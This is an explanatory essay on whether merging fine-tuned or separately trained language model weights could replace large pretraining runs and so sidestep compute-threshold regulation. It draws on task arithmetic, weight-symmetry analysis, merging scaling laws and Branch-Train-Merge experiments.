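# Can Merging Model Weights Replace Large-Scale Pretraining?

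## What merging is and what the argument claims

Weight merging makes one neural network out of several. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Large language models have billions of them. When two networks have the same shape, each weight in one has a counterpart at the same position in the other, so a developer can average every pair and load the results into a third network of that shape. This takes no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how merging went from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development in about two years.

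Merging matters to AI governance because some laws attach duties to a model based on how much computation its training took. Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of computation, while merging takes very little. If developers could train many small models and merge them into one strong model, those laws would not cover it. A common reply is that merging cannot do this because it works only on models derived from the same base model, which itself took a lot of computation to train.

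### Training, loss and compute

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to improve the network's predictions. Developers of language models usually spend most of their effort on the first stage, pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains a copy of the base model on a smaller, narrower set of data, such as medical questions or computer code, to produce an expert. Developers can make any number of experts from one base model, since copying it takes almost no effort.

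Loss measures how badly a model predicts. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 64 equally likely tokens, as Lascarides explains in lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course. Lower is better for both measures. Two models' scores are comparable only on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

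Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the developer chooses model size well and has enough data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. This regularity is the main reason regulators treat compute as a rough indicator of ability.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues also supplied the usual estimate. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

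training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their scaling predictions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to their budget of 5.76 × 10²³. The formula is still in general use. It appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends it to regulators alongside a second count based on hardware use.

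### The plain average and the task vector

The simplest merge averages the experts' weights position by position. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did this in *Model soups* with models they had fine-tuned from the same initial weights.

A different way of writing a merge begins from the base. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as an expert's weights minus the base's weights, in other words the list of all the changes that fine-tuning made. They added several task vectors together, multiplied the total by a scaling factor, and put the result back on top of the base. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) has the slightly more general form, in which every expert has its own scale:

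merged weights = base + λ₁ × (expert 1 − base) + λ₂ × (expert 2 − base) + …

The plain average is the special case in which every λ equals one divided by the number of experts. A made-up network with three weights and two experts shows this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Expert A | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.90 |
| Expert B | 0.40 | −0.80 | 2.10 |
| A − base | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
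| B − base | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Average difference | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Base + average difference | 0.55 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0.55 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

The last two rows agree, and would for any numbers, because each expert is the base plus its own changes. Averaging the experts therefore keeps the whole base and averages the changes. On weight 2, expert B's change of 0.40 shrinks to 0.20 because expert A made no change there. On weight 3, the experts' changes are opposite and cancel, so the merge returns to the base's value. This dilution and cancellation are a reason to choose a larger λ than the plain average implies. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs by testing on held-out data.

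This formula alone does not establish the governance argument, in which the base comes through whole and the merge adds only the fine-tuning. The same identity holds if one subtracts the same list of numbers from both experts and adds it back at the end, whatever the numbers are. The base is special because it is itself a working model and, usually, because the experts have not moved far from it. Experiments have to confirm both, because they depend on how the models were trained.

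Merging differs from ensembling, which keeps the models separate, runs each of them on every input and combines their predictions. An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much compute to run as one model, while a merge of ten takes the same compute as one. *M-Loss* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why the plain average of models fine-tuned from a shared base can behave much like their ensemble.

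### The hope and the argument against it

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or limits. Someone who wanted a strong model without those duties might train ten models, each with a fifth of the threshold compute, and merge them, hoping to match a single model trained with twice the threshold compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expresses a milder version of this hope. It describes how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used very little compute to merge existing open models into one that outscored them, and suggests that the method could be a "game-changer" if it generalises.

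The argument on the other side has three premises.

1. Averaging weights produces a good model only when the models share a common base.
2. That base accounts for most of the compute, and most of the general ability, in each expert.
3. Merging adds to the base only what fine-tuning added to the experts.

The conclusion is that merging cannot turn many small training runs into the equivalent of one large run. In discussing policy, Erben and colleagues say that if developers merge two independently trained models, the recorded compute may be the sum of both, but capability does not rise in proportion.

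Surveys of the field support the need for a common base, at least as a description of current practice. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained start the most important factor in whether large language models merge well. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) treats it as a requirement and leaves the merging of models trained from scratch on different tasks to future work. Separately trained networks keep similar features at different positions, so a naive average mixes unrelated weights. Researchers have partly worked around this obstacle. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), gives a method for networks that share a task but started from different random weights, which rearranges the weights into a common order before averaging them. "Only" in premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general statement about neural networks. The argument requires the narrower claim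 that no such method lets developers pool the general ability of separately pretrained language models.

Premise 2 combines a claim about compute with a claim about ability, and one can be true without the other. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, they cite about 20% of total compute for everything after pretraining, which produced a disproportionate gain in reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* raises the same problem for compute thresholds in general, because a model could stay far below a threshold and still exceed the capabilities it was meant to catch if training after pretraining keeps yielding so much ability per FLOP.

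Premise 3 is true of the weights by construction, because the formula combines only the base and the experts' changes. It is not true of abilities by construction, because a network's behaviour is not a simple sum over its weights, and a merge can do things that no single parent does well. But the reported gains are often small. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 publicly available models for task vectors that would help a language model already fine-tuned on one of four text-classification tasks. The best additions raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. A defensible reading of premise 3 is that merging yields improvements on the scale of fine-tuning and should not be expected to match a second pretraining run.

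Even if all this is granted, the conclusion depends on how much of their training the models must do in common, and on how much of their separate training survives averaging. The premises leave both open. Suppose that models must share an ancestor to merge, but that a short period of common pretraining is enough. A group could then train an ancestor with little compute, hand out copies, and let each member continue pretraining separately with ten times the compute used for the ancestor. Premise 1 would hold, but premise 2 would fail because most of the compute would go into the branches. The argument as it stands doesn't rule out a useful merge at the end.

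### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of merging and compute often conflate three questions: whether a merged model outperforms the models it was made from, whether it matches a model trained with their combined compute, and whether a regulator would count that combined compute.

The evidence on whether a merged model beats its parents is mixed and depends on the recipe. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best of the 72 models scored 80.38%, and the plain average of all of them scored 79.97%. A selective average, which added a model only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, scored 81.03%. With a much larger image model, the selective average scored 90.94% and the best parent 90.78%. Those parents had all learned the same task. Ilharco and colleagues merged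 image models fine-tuned on different tasks. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The merge of eight is more useful than any one parent to someone who needs all eight tasks, but worse than the specialist for someone who needs only one.

Hyperdimensional bases its case on a result of this kind, in which a merged model outscored its parents. That is little evidence of whether the merged model matches one trained with the parents' combined compute. In the CLIP experiment, 72 rounds of fine-tuning and careful selection produced a gain of 0.65 percentage points over the best single model.

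The comparison with summed compute is much more demanding, as the scaling work of Hoffmann and colleagues illustrates. They modelled loss as the sum of three terms: a floor that no model can get below, a term that shrinks as parameters increase, and a term that shrinks as training tokens increase. Suppose ten models of 7 billion parameters are each trained on 140 billion tokens, for a combined compute of 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so a developer with that whole budget would train a single model of about 22 billion parameters on about 440 billion tokens. The merged model still has 7 billion parameters, so even if it kept everything the ten had learned from their combined 1.4 trillion tokens, it would improve only the token term.

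Some experiments come close to this comparison for fine-tuning alone. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight experts made from PaLM-2, a Google language model, with up to 64 billion parameters each. They compared the merges with one model fine-tuned on all the experts' tasks together. When the experts were large and came from a strong base, the merge of eight often did better than the jointly trained model on tasks that neither had trained on. This supports merging as a substitute for joint fine-tuning, but every model in the comparison began from the same kind of pretrained base, so the result is not evidence about whether merging can replace pretraining.

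Whether a regulator would count the compute depends on accounting rules. In the law-firm note *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned observes that merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine. Suppose a base took 100 units of compute to pretrain and each of eight experts took 1 more unit to fine-tune. A regulator who counted only the work done since the base's release would get 8 units for the merge. Adding up the full history of every expert gives 808, because the same pretraining run is counted eight times. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding each expert's own compute, which gives 108. They argue that counting every parent in full would overstate how much capability the merge gained.

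## Why averaging works near a shared base

A network with two neurons is enough to show how averaging can ruin two working models. The network takes one number, x. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by an output weight and adds the two results. With input weights of 1 and −1 and both output weights equal to 1, the first neuron handles positive numbers, the second handles negative numbers, and the network computes |x|, the absolute value of x.

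Swapping the two neurons changes the weights and leaves the function alone. The input weights become −1 and 1, and the network still computes |x|. Averaging the two versions position by position gives this:

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

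The averaged network outputs zero for every x. An ensemble of the two networks would return |x|, since they agree on every input. The averaged network fails only because averaging pairs a neuron for positive numbers with a neuron for negative ones.

Swapping neurons is one kind of weight symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the general rule. The rows of one layer's weight matrix can be reordered without changing the outputs, as long as that layer's biases (the constants that each neuron adds) and the columns of the next layer's matrix are reordered to match. By the paper's count, a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, and ResNet50, a standard image network, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Which ordering a training run reaches depends on its random seed, so two runs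 that start from different random weights have almost no chance of reaching the same one.

### More symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the design behind current large language models, have further symmetries. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Feed-forward layers contain neurons that can be reordered as above. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which computes how much information every token should take from the others.

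*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies these symmetries. The order of the attention heads is arbitrary because the layer adds up their results. One can also rotate the whole residual stream. Many transformers normalise each token's vector by its length (RMSNorm), which rotation does not change, so the weights that read from the stream can undo the rotation exactly. As *ARO* (2026) points out, this works only if the same rotation is applied to the token embeddings, every layer and the output stage. Because rotations vary continuously, such a transformer has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, whereas reordering alone would give a finite number.

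The third kind of symmetry lies inside each attention head. A query matrix and a key matrix turn a pair of tokens into two short lists of numbers, and the head multiplies these lists together to get a score. Multiplying all the queries by 4 and dividing all the keys by 4 therefore leaves every score the same. More generally, any invertible matrix R in the queries cancels against its inverse in the keys. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, have the same freedom.

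Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, work out what averaging does here. Take a head, and a second version of it with queries multiplied by c and keys divided by c. The two versions produce identical scores. Averaging the query matrices and the key matrices separately multiplies every score by

(1 + c)(1 + 1/c) / 4

For c = 4, the average query matrix is 2.5 times the original and the average key matrix is 0.625 times the original, so the scores grow by a factor of about 1.56. The head turns scores into shares of attention with an exponential function. A token that scores 2 points above the only other token in both parents gets 88% of the attention in each parent and 96% in the merge. The growth factor is 1 only when c = 1, and it reaches about 25 when c = 100. When c = −1, the average queries and keys are all zero,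 so every score is zero. Averaging removed the two-neuron network's output in a similar way.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating queries and keys. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that this removes most of the freedom between queries and keys. The coordinates can still be rotated and rescaled, but only in pairs. For a head with 128 coordinates, the number of free choices falls from 16,384 to 128. Multiplying everything by c is still allowed, so the example above applies to these models too. Rotary encoding does not affect the freedom between values and outputs.

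### Measuring whether two models can be averaged

Researchers test whether two models are compatible by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the loss along the way. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two sets of weights, L for the loss and t for the fraction of the distance covered. The loss barrier, in the form that Theus and colleagues and Tran and colleagues use, is

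barrier = the maximum, over t from 0 to 1, of L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)]

The bracketed term is the average of the two models' losses, taken in the same proportions as the blend of their weights. A plain merge of two models is the point at t = ½. When the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, which means that no blend of them has a noticeably higher loss than the corresponding average.

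Definitions vary slightly. Ainsworth and colleagues subtract the simple average of the two parents' losses, while Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two. The two definitions agree when the parents have equal losses. They can give different numbers for experts in different subjects, whose losses on the same text may differ a lot.

In the two-neuron example, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the loss is the squared error. Both parents have a loss of zero. The network a fraction t of the way along the line between them outputs |1 − 2t| times the right answer. At the midpoint it outputs zero, and the loss is the average of x², which is ⅓. The barrier is therefore ⅓, even though both parents compute the same function.

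### What a shared base changes

Fine-tuned copies of one base share a coordinate system because they begin with the same neuron order, the same rotation of the residual stream and the same division of labour between queries and keys. Suppose two developers fine-tune copies of the original |x| network, and only the input weights move. Expert A ends with weights 1.2 and −1, and expert B with 1 and −0.8. Their average has weights 1.1 and −0.9, and its output is midway between the experts' outputs for every x. If expert B had instead started from the swapped network and learned the same function, its weights would be −0.8 and 1, and averaging would give a useless network with weights 0.2 and 0.

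According to Crisostomi, fine-tuned models merge much more easily than independently trained ones partly because pretraining has already fixed the arrangement of the neurons. This also explains why a task vector is tied to its base model. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has fine-tuned one release of a model and wants to transfer the changes to a new release with the same architecture. If the releases come from different initial weights, data or training methods, adding the old task vector to the new weights may not work, because the vector lists changes to particular positions, and those positions may do something else in the new model.

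Models fine-tuned from the same base can still become misaligned, because fine-tuning can change weights in ways that leave a model's function the same as well as in ways that alter it. Maurya and colleagues merge experts from a common base by combining the query-key product as a single object, and they report better results than strong existing methods. Part of that improvement may come from avoiding this misalignment, but their method also corrects errors layer by layer, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

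The experts must also stay reasonably close to each other. Song and Zheng show that when two models are merged, the merge's loss exceeds the parents' average loss by at most S/8 times the squared distance between the parents' weights, where S is the maximum curvature of the loss. Doubling the distance quadruples this bound. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually lie much closer together than models trained from separate random starts, so the bound is tighter for them.

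The behaviour of fine-tuned models also gives indirect evidence that they stay close to their base. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Even at positions in a text where the two models' predictions had clearly diverged, the trained model's top choice of token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with one training method and more than 90% with another. Small changes in behaviour do not guarantee small changes in weights, but the result is consistent with fine-tuning adjusting an existing model.

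### The loss of k averaged experts

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about what happens to the loss as a developer averages more experts from one base. It starts from a second-order expansion, which approximates the loss near the base by its value, slope and curvature there. For a small change d to the base's weights θ₀,

L(θ₀ + d) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

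Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gᵀd is the sum of each slope times the change in that weight. H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures, and dᵀHd is large when the weights change in directions where the loss curves steeply.

Each expert's update v is its task vector. Wang and colleagues treat the experts as random draws from a population of possible experts whose updates have mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean is what the updates have in common, and the covariance describes how they differ. The merge multiplies each of the k updates by c/k and adds them all to the base, where c is an overall scale and c = 1 gives the plain average.

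The rest of the derivation has three steps.

1. The merge's total update has mean cμ, however many experts there are. Its covariance is c²Σ/k, because averaging k independent draws divides their variance by k.
2. In the expansion, the slope term depends only on the mean, so it contributes c gᵀμ.
3. The curvature term depends on both. The mean contributes ½c² μᵀHμ, and the remaining scatter contributes ½c² Tr(HΣ)/k. Tr(HΣ), the trace of the product of the two tables, adds up the experts' variance in every direction, weighted by the curvature in that direction.

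Putting these together gives

expected loss ≈ floor + A/k

floor = L(θ₀) + c gᵀμ + ½c² μᵀHμ

A = ½c² Tr(HΣ)

In a made-up example with a single weight, the base's loss is 1.00, the slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 2. The experts' updates have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.09, and the merge uses their plain average. The floor is then 1.00 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.94, and A is 0.09.

| Experts averaged | A/k | Expected loss |
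|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 1.030 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.963 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.951 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.940 |

A single expert is, on average, worse than the base on this loss, because the part of its update that is specific to it raises the loss more than the shared part lowers it. Averaging two experts already gives a lower loss than the base. It also achieves half of the total improvement that averaging can bring over a single expert, and averaging ten achieves 90%. Wang and colleagues also prove that the typical spread of the loss between different selections of k experts falls in proportion to 1/√k. They fit a law of the same form to thousands of real merges.

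The proof assumes that the loss is smooth near the base, that every expert has equal weight in the merge, and that the updates have no extreme outliers. Wang and colleagues also use an approximation to H with no downward curvature, which guarantees that A is not negative. If the experts differed mainly in directions where the loss curves downward, averaging them would raise the loss. For methods that trim or rescale task vectors before averaging, the theorem applies to the processed vectors.

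Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, derive a matching result from the same kind of expansion. Where the loss surface curves upwards in every direction, the merged model's loss is below the average of its parents' losses by half the curvature-weighted variance of their updates. The gain is therefore larger when the experts' updates differ widely. Because it is measured against the parents' average loss, a large gain can simply mean that the parents were poor.

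They also checked whether a real model behaves like this. They split 136 instruction-following tasks into four groups, fine-tuned a copy of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each group, and measured the loss along the lines between the copies. The barrier was exactly zero on all six lines between pairs and on the four lines from the copies to the merge. The merge averaged 57.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for one model trained on all the tasks together.

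### What follows for the argument about compute

The theorem supports half of premise 1, the claim that averaging works only when the parents share a base. It assumes a shared base, measuring every update from the same θ₀, and shows that averaging works if the updates are small. It does not show that averaging must fail otherwise. The argument for "only" comes from the symmetries, and it applies to naively averaging separately trained networks, not to averaging them after undoing the differences in coordinates.

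Mathematically, θ₀ can be any common ancestor of the models, even one that has barely begun pretraining, as long as the later updates are small enough for the expansion to hold.

The floor in the formula does not depend on k, the number of experts, which is what matters for premise 3. Adding experts only reduces the penalty from their disagreements. If ten experts each make similar progress from the base, their average has made about as much progress as any one of them, with less noise.

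A developer could try to add up the experts' progress by summing their updates instead of averaging them, which sets c = k. In the one-weight example with eight experts, the sum moves the weight by 1.6 on average instead of 0.2. The slope term improves from −0.10 to −0.80, but the curvature term rises from 0.04 to 2.56 and the scatter adds another 0.72. The expected loss is 3.48, compared with 1.00 for the base. Moderate scaling can help, as the experiments with task vectors found, but the curvature penalty grows with the square of the scale, while the slope benefit grows only linearly.

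Choi and Kim's measurements show the same limit on movement in a real model. After six passes through the data, the jointly trained model had moved 34.6 units from the starting weights, while the merge had moved only 11.9. Between half a pass and six passes, the joint model's loss on the training mixture fell from 0.71 to 0.06, while the merge's changed little, rising from 1.20 to 1.33. The merge still did better on the benchmarks, so memorisation probably explains much of the joint model's advantage on the training data.

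The theorem gives weaker support to the idea that a merge must stay close to the base in ability. In the full proof, Wang and colleagues first expand the loss around the mean expert, θ₀ + cμ, and the A/k term appears directly in that expansion. They then rewrite the floor in terms of the base, which introduces an error that can grow with the cube of the mean update's length and does not shrink as experts are added. The floor is therefore the loss of the mean expert, which is close to the base's loss after a little fine-tuning. If all the experts had continued with long and similar pretraining, the floor could be much lower than the base's loss, and much of the merge's ability would come from training done after the split.

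### A merge is no larger than its parents

A merged model has no more parameters than any one of its parents, which limits what it can represent. A network with two neurons of the kind described earlier, each with its own bias, computes a line that bends in at most two places. An ensemble of two such networks can bend in up to four places, but averaging their weights produces another two-neuron network, which can bend in at most two.

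Maurya and colleagues describe a version of this inside attention. The width of a head limits how many independent features it can use to compare tokens. Experts in different tasks may use different features, so a merged head may need to be wider than any expert's head to reproduce all their comparisons. When Maurya and colleagues made the merged heads moderately wider, performance improved, but the model had more parameters and took more compute to run.

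A group that pools compute by merging can avoid ending up with a small model by choosing large parents from the start. Ten members could each train a model of 70 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. By the usual formula, each would use about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what Chinchilla took. Their merge would be as large as Chinchilla, so its size would not stop it from matching Chinchilla.

### How far the expansion reaches

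A second-order expansion is a local approximation. Wang and colleagues bound its error by a constant times the cube of the distance from the point of expansion. Doubling the distance multiplies the curvature term by four and the error bound by eight. Beyond some distance the bound is too loose to be useful, and the theorem supports no prediction of success or failure.

Longer fine-tuning moves models further from their base. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) tracked the weights of a 4-billion-parameter language model during supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Moderate training changed the weights smoothly and modestly, while excessive training pushed a small subset of them very far from the base.

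Merges tend to get worse as a result, even while the experts improve. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models fine-tuned for 256 steps averaged 88.4% accuracy on their own tasks, and 90.0% after 2,048 steps. Yet with three common merging methods, merges of the earlier versions were about 3% more accurate than merges of the later ones. With T5, a family of language models, the experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same interval, while the merges became at least 2.4% less accurate.

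Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect of longer fine-tuning on a merged model depends on the merging method. They fine-tuned small Qwen 3.5 models into experts in five domains and saved versions at up to five times the training length that was best for each expert alone. At five times that length, the accuracy of the plain average had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. Methods that discard small or conflicting changes before averaging held up well, and one of them, TIES, did best with experts trained past their own optimum.

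The loss barrier between the experts in that study rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the models never left the valley around the base, and that noise within it degraded the plain average. They trained only low-rank adapters, which restrict the changes fine-tuning can make, so full fine-tuning might move models further from the base. Accuracy also dropped sharply even though the barrier was moderate, so the barrier is an imperfect guide to merge quality.

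All of these experts started from a fully pretrained model, and Kozodoi and colleagues trained theirs on only 10,000 examples per domain. Even a run five times the best length for such training is tiny compared with pretraining. Training a common ancestor with little compute and then training separate branches for a long time is well outside the range of these experiments.

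## How much pretraining must be shared

One way to find out how much pretraining networks must share is to copy a network at different points in its training, train the copies separately, and check whether averaging their weights still gives a good network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network from random weights for a set number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random distortions.

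Frankle and colleagues blended the two finished networks in 30 proportions and recorded how far the error rate rose above the average of the two networks' error rates. They counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. When they split a network at the start, so that the copies shared only their random initial weights, the worst blends did no better than guessing. The exception was LeNet, a very small network that reads handwritten digits. The other networks needed some shared training before the split to blend without a barrier.

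| Network | Images | Share of training before the split |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

These figures measure error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared phase, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at every split point tested.

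A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which might explain the result by itself. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full length of a normal run after the split, however late it came. The barriers did not change. Copies of a ResNet-20 could therefore share 2,000 steps of training, train separately for another 63,000 steps each (more than 30 times as many), and still average well.

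That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to pool compute from a common ancestor that needs little training. But the copies learned the same task from the same images, and the test shows only whether their average performs about as well as they do, not whether it gains anything from the second copy's training.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied the unstable early period more closely in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained both copies of a ResNet-20 on the same data in the same order, but changed one copy slightly at the split. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier by the end. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way into training did much less damage. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so mismatched neuron order is not the only reason averaging fails. The copies had probably learned different functions.

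More shared training does not always make later copies easier to average. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, and the language model OLMo showed a similar tendency on mathematics problems. They suspect that very long pretraining makes a model brittle. In these language models, the distance between two copies' weights also predicted the barrier between them poorly, which limits the practical use of bounds based on distance.

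### Branch-Train-Merge

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) varied the shared phase for language models. The method is mainly meant to avoid the constant communication between processors that large training runs require, and it has three steps.

1. In a seed phase, one model trains on a mixture of texts.
2. The developer copies the seed model and continues pretraining each copy on a single domain, such as US court opinions, with no communication between the copies.
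3. The developer combines the resulting experts, either as an ensemble or by averaging their weights.

The main experiments trained models of 125 million, 350 million, 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters on eight domains, and used another eight domains only for evaluation. The baseline was an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all eight training domains with the same total compute. Half of the weight updates were in the seed phase. The eight experts then divided the GPUs equally, so at the largest size each expert trained on 16 GPUs, while the ordinary model used 128.

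The seed phase thus took half of the compute and each branch took one sixteenth, so eight-ninths of each expert's training was shared. The branches could also run at different times, so Li and colleagues never needed more than two eight-GPU machines at once for this stage, while the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 16.

A separate experiment on the two smaller sizes varied the length of the seed phase while keeping total compute fixed. With no seed phase, the averaged models had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the branches had started from the same random weights. An ordinary model of 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.5 across all 16 domains. An ensemble of the unseeded branches scored 18.3 at the same size, so the failure came from averaging their weights, not from the branches themselves.

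Averaged models did best when about 60–70% of the updates were shared, but performance varied little over a wide range of seed lengths, and a much shorter seed phase was enough on the training domains. On the evaluation domains, the 125-million-parameter average needed 60% or more to reach its best performance, while the 350-million-parameter average needed about 40%. If larger models need proportionally less shared training, pooling would get easier with scale, but two small model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

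Ensembles depended far less on the seed phase. A seed phase of only 10% clearly improved them, and their results barely changed between 20% and 80%. A good ensemble of branches with little shared training therefore doesn't show that their weights can be averaged.

### One average or eight

The main experiments compared several ways of combining the experts. These are the perplexities on the eight training domains, with half of the updates shared:

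| | 125M | 350M | 750M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Uniform average of the experts | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Most suitable single expert for each domain | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Average weighted for each domain | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Ensemble | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the weighted average scored 13.4, better than the ordinary model's 14.2. This doesn't show that eight branches can merge into one model that beats ordinary training on the same budget, because Li and colleagues used a different merged model for each test domain, such as court opinions or web pages. For each domain, they took a sample of its text, used the experts' predictions to estimate the probability that the text came from each training domain, and turned those probabilities into weights for the average.

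Half of the improvement over the ordinary model came from choosing the right expert for each domain. Using only that expert, without averaging, scored 13.8.

The uniform average is one model for all eight domains, and it did worse than ordinary training at every size. At 1.3 billion parameters its perplexity was 18.0, which means its loss was about 9% higher than the ordinary model's. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a gap of that size for a model trained with roughly a fifth of the compute, but the law was not fitted to these texts, so the figure is only indicative. The gap was smaller on the eight evaluation domains, where the uniform average's perplexity was 19.5 and the ordinary model's was 18.4.

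The result is weak partly because a uniform average of eight experts scales each expert's changes down to one eighth, and some of those changes cancel each other out. A fixed average with better-chosen coefficients might do better, but the merged model would still have to handle every domain.

### Similar branches and unusual seeds

Someone trying to replace a large general training run would probably want generalist branches. Li and colleagues tested such branches by pooling the eight domains and dividing the text at random, so every branch trained on the same kind of mixture. They kept the seed phase at half of the updates. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ensemble of these branches had a perplexity of 18.9 over all 16 domains, compared with 16.3 for the ordinary model and 14.6 for the ensemble of domain experts.

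The random-split models performed worse than one ordinary run with the same total compute, even though the ensemble left each branch's weights unchanged. In the main experiments, ensembles beat every weight average, so averaging the branches would probably have done no better. Li and colleagues suggest that the branches made similar mistakes, which an ensemble can do little to correct. Each branch had also trained on much less text than the ordinary model.

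Newer work complicates this result but does not overturn it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles of separately trained models with larger single models that used the same training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as models grew. The paper's fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually reach a lower loss than single models, but this prediction does not cover merged models.

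What the seed model learns also seems to matter. In another experiment at 125 million parameters, however, Li and colleagues trained the seed model on a single source, and even when that source was JavaScript code, the ensemble scored 22.0 across all domains, against 22.7 for the ordinary model. They took this as a sign that starting from some trained checkpoint is what counts, perhaps regardless of its quality.

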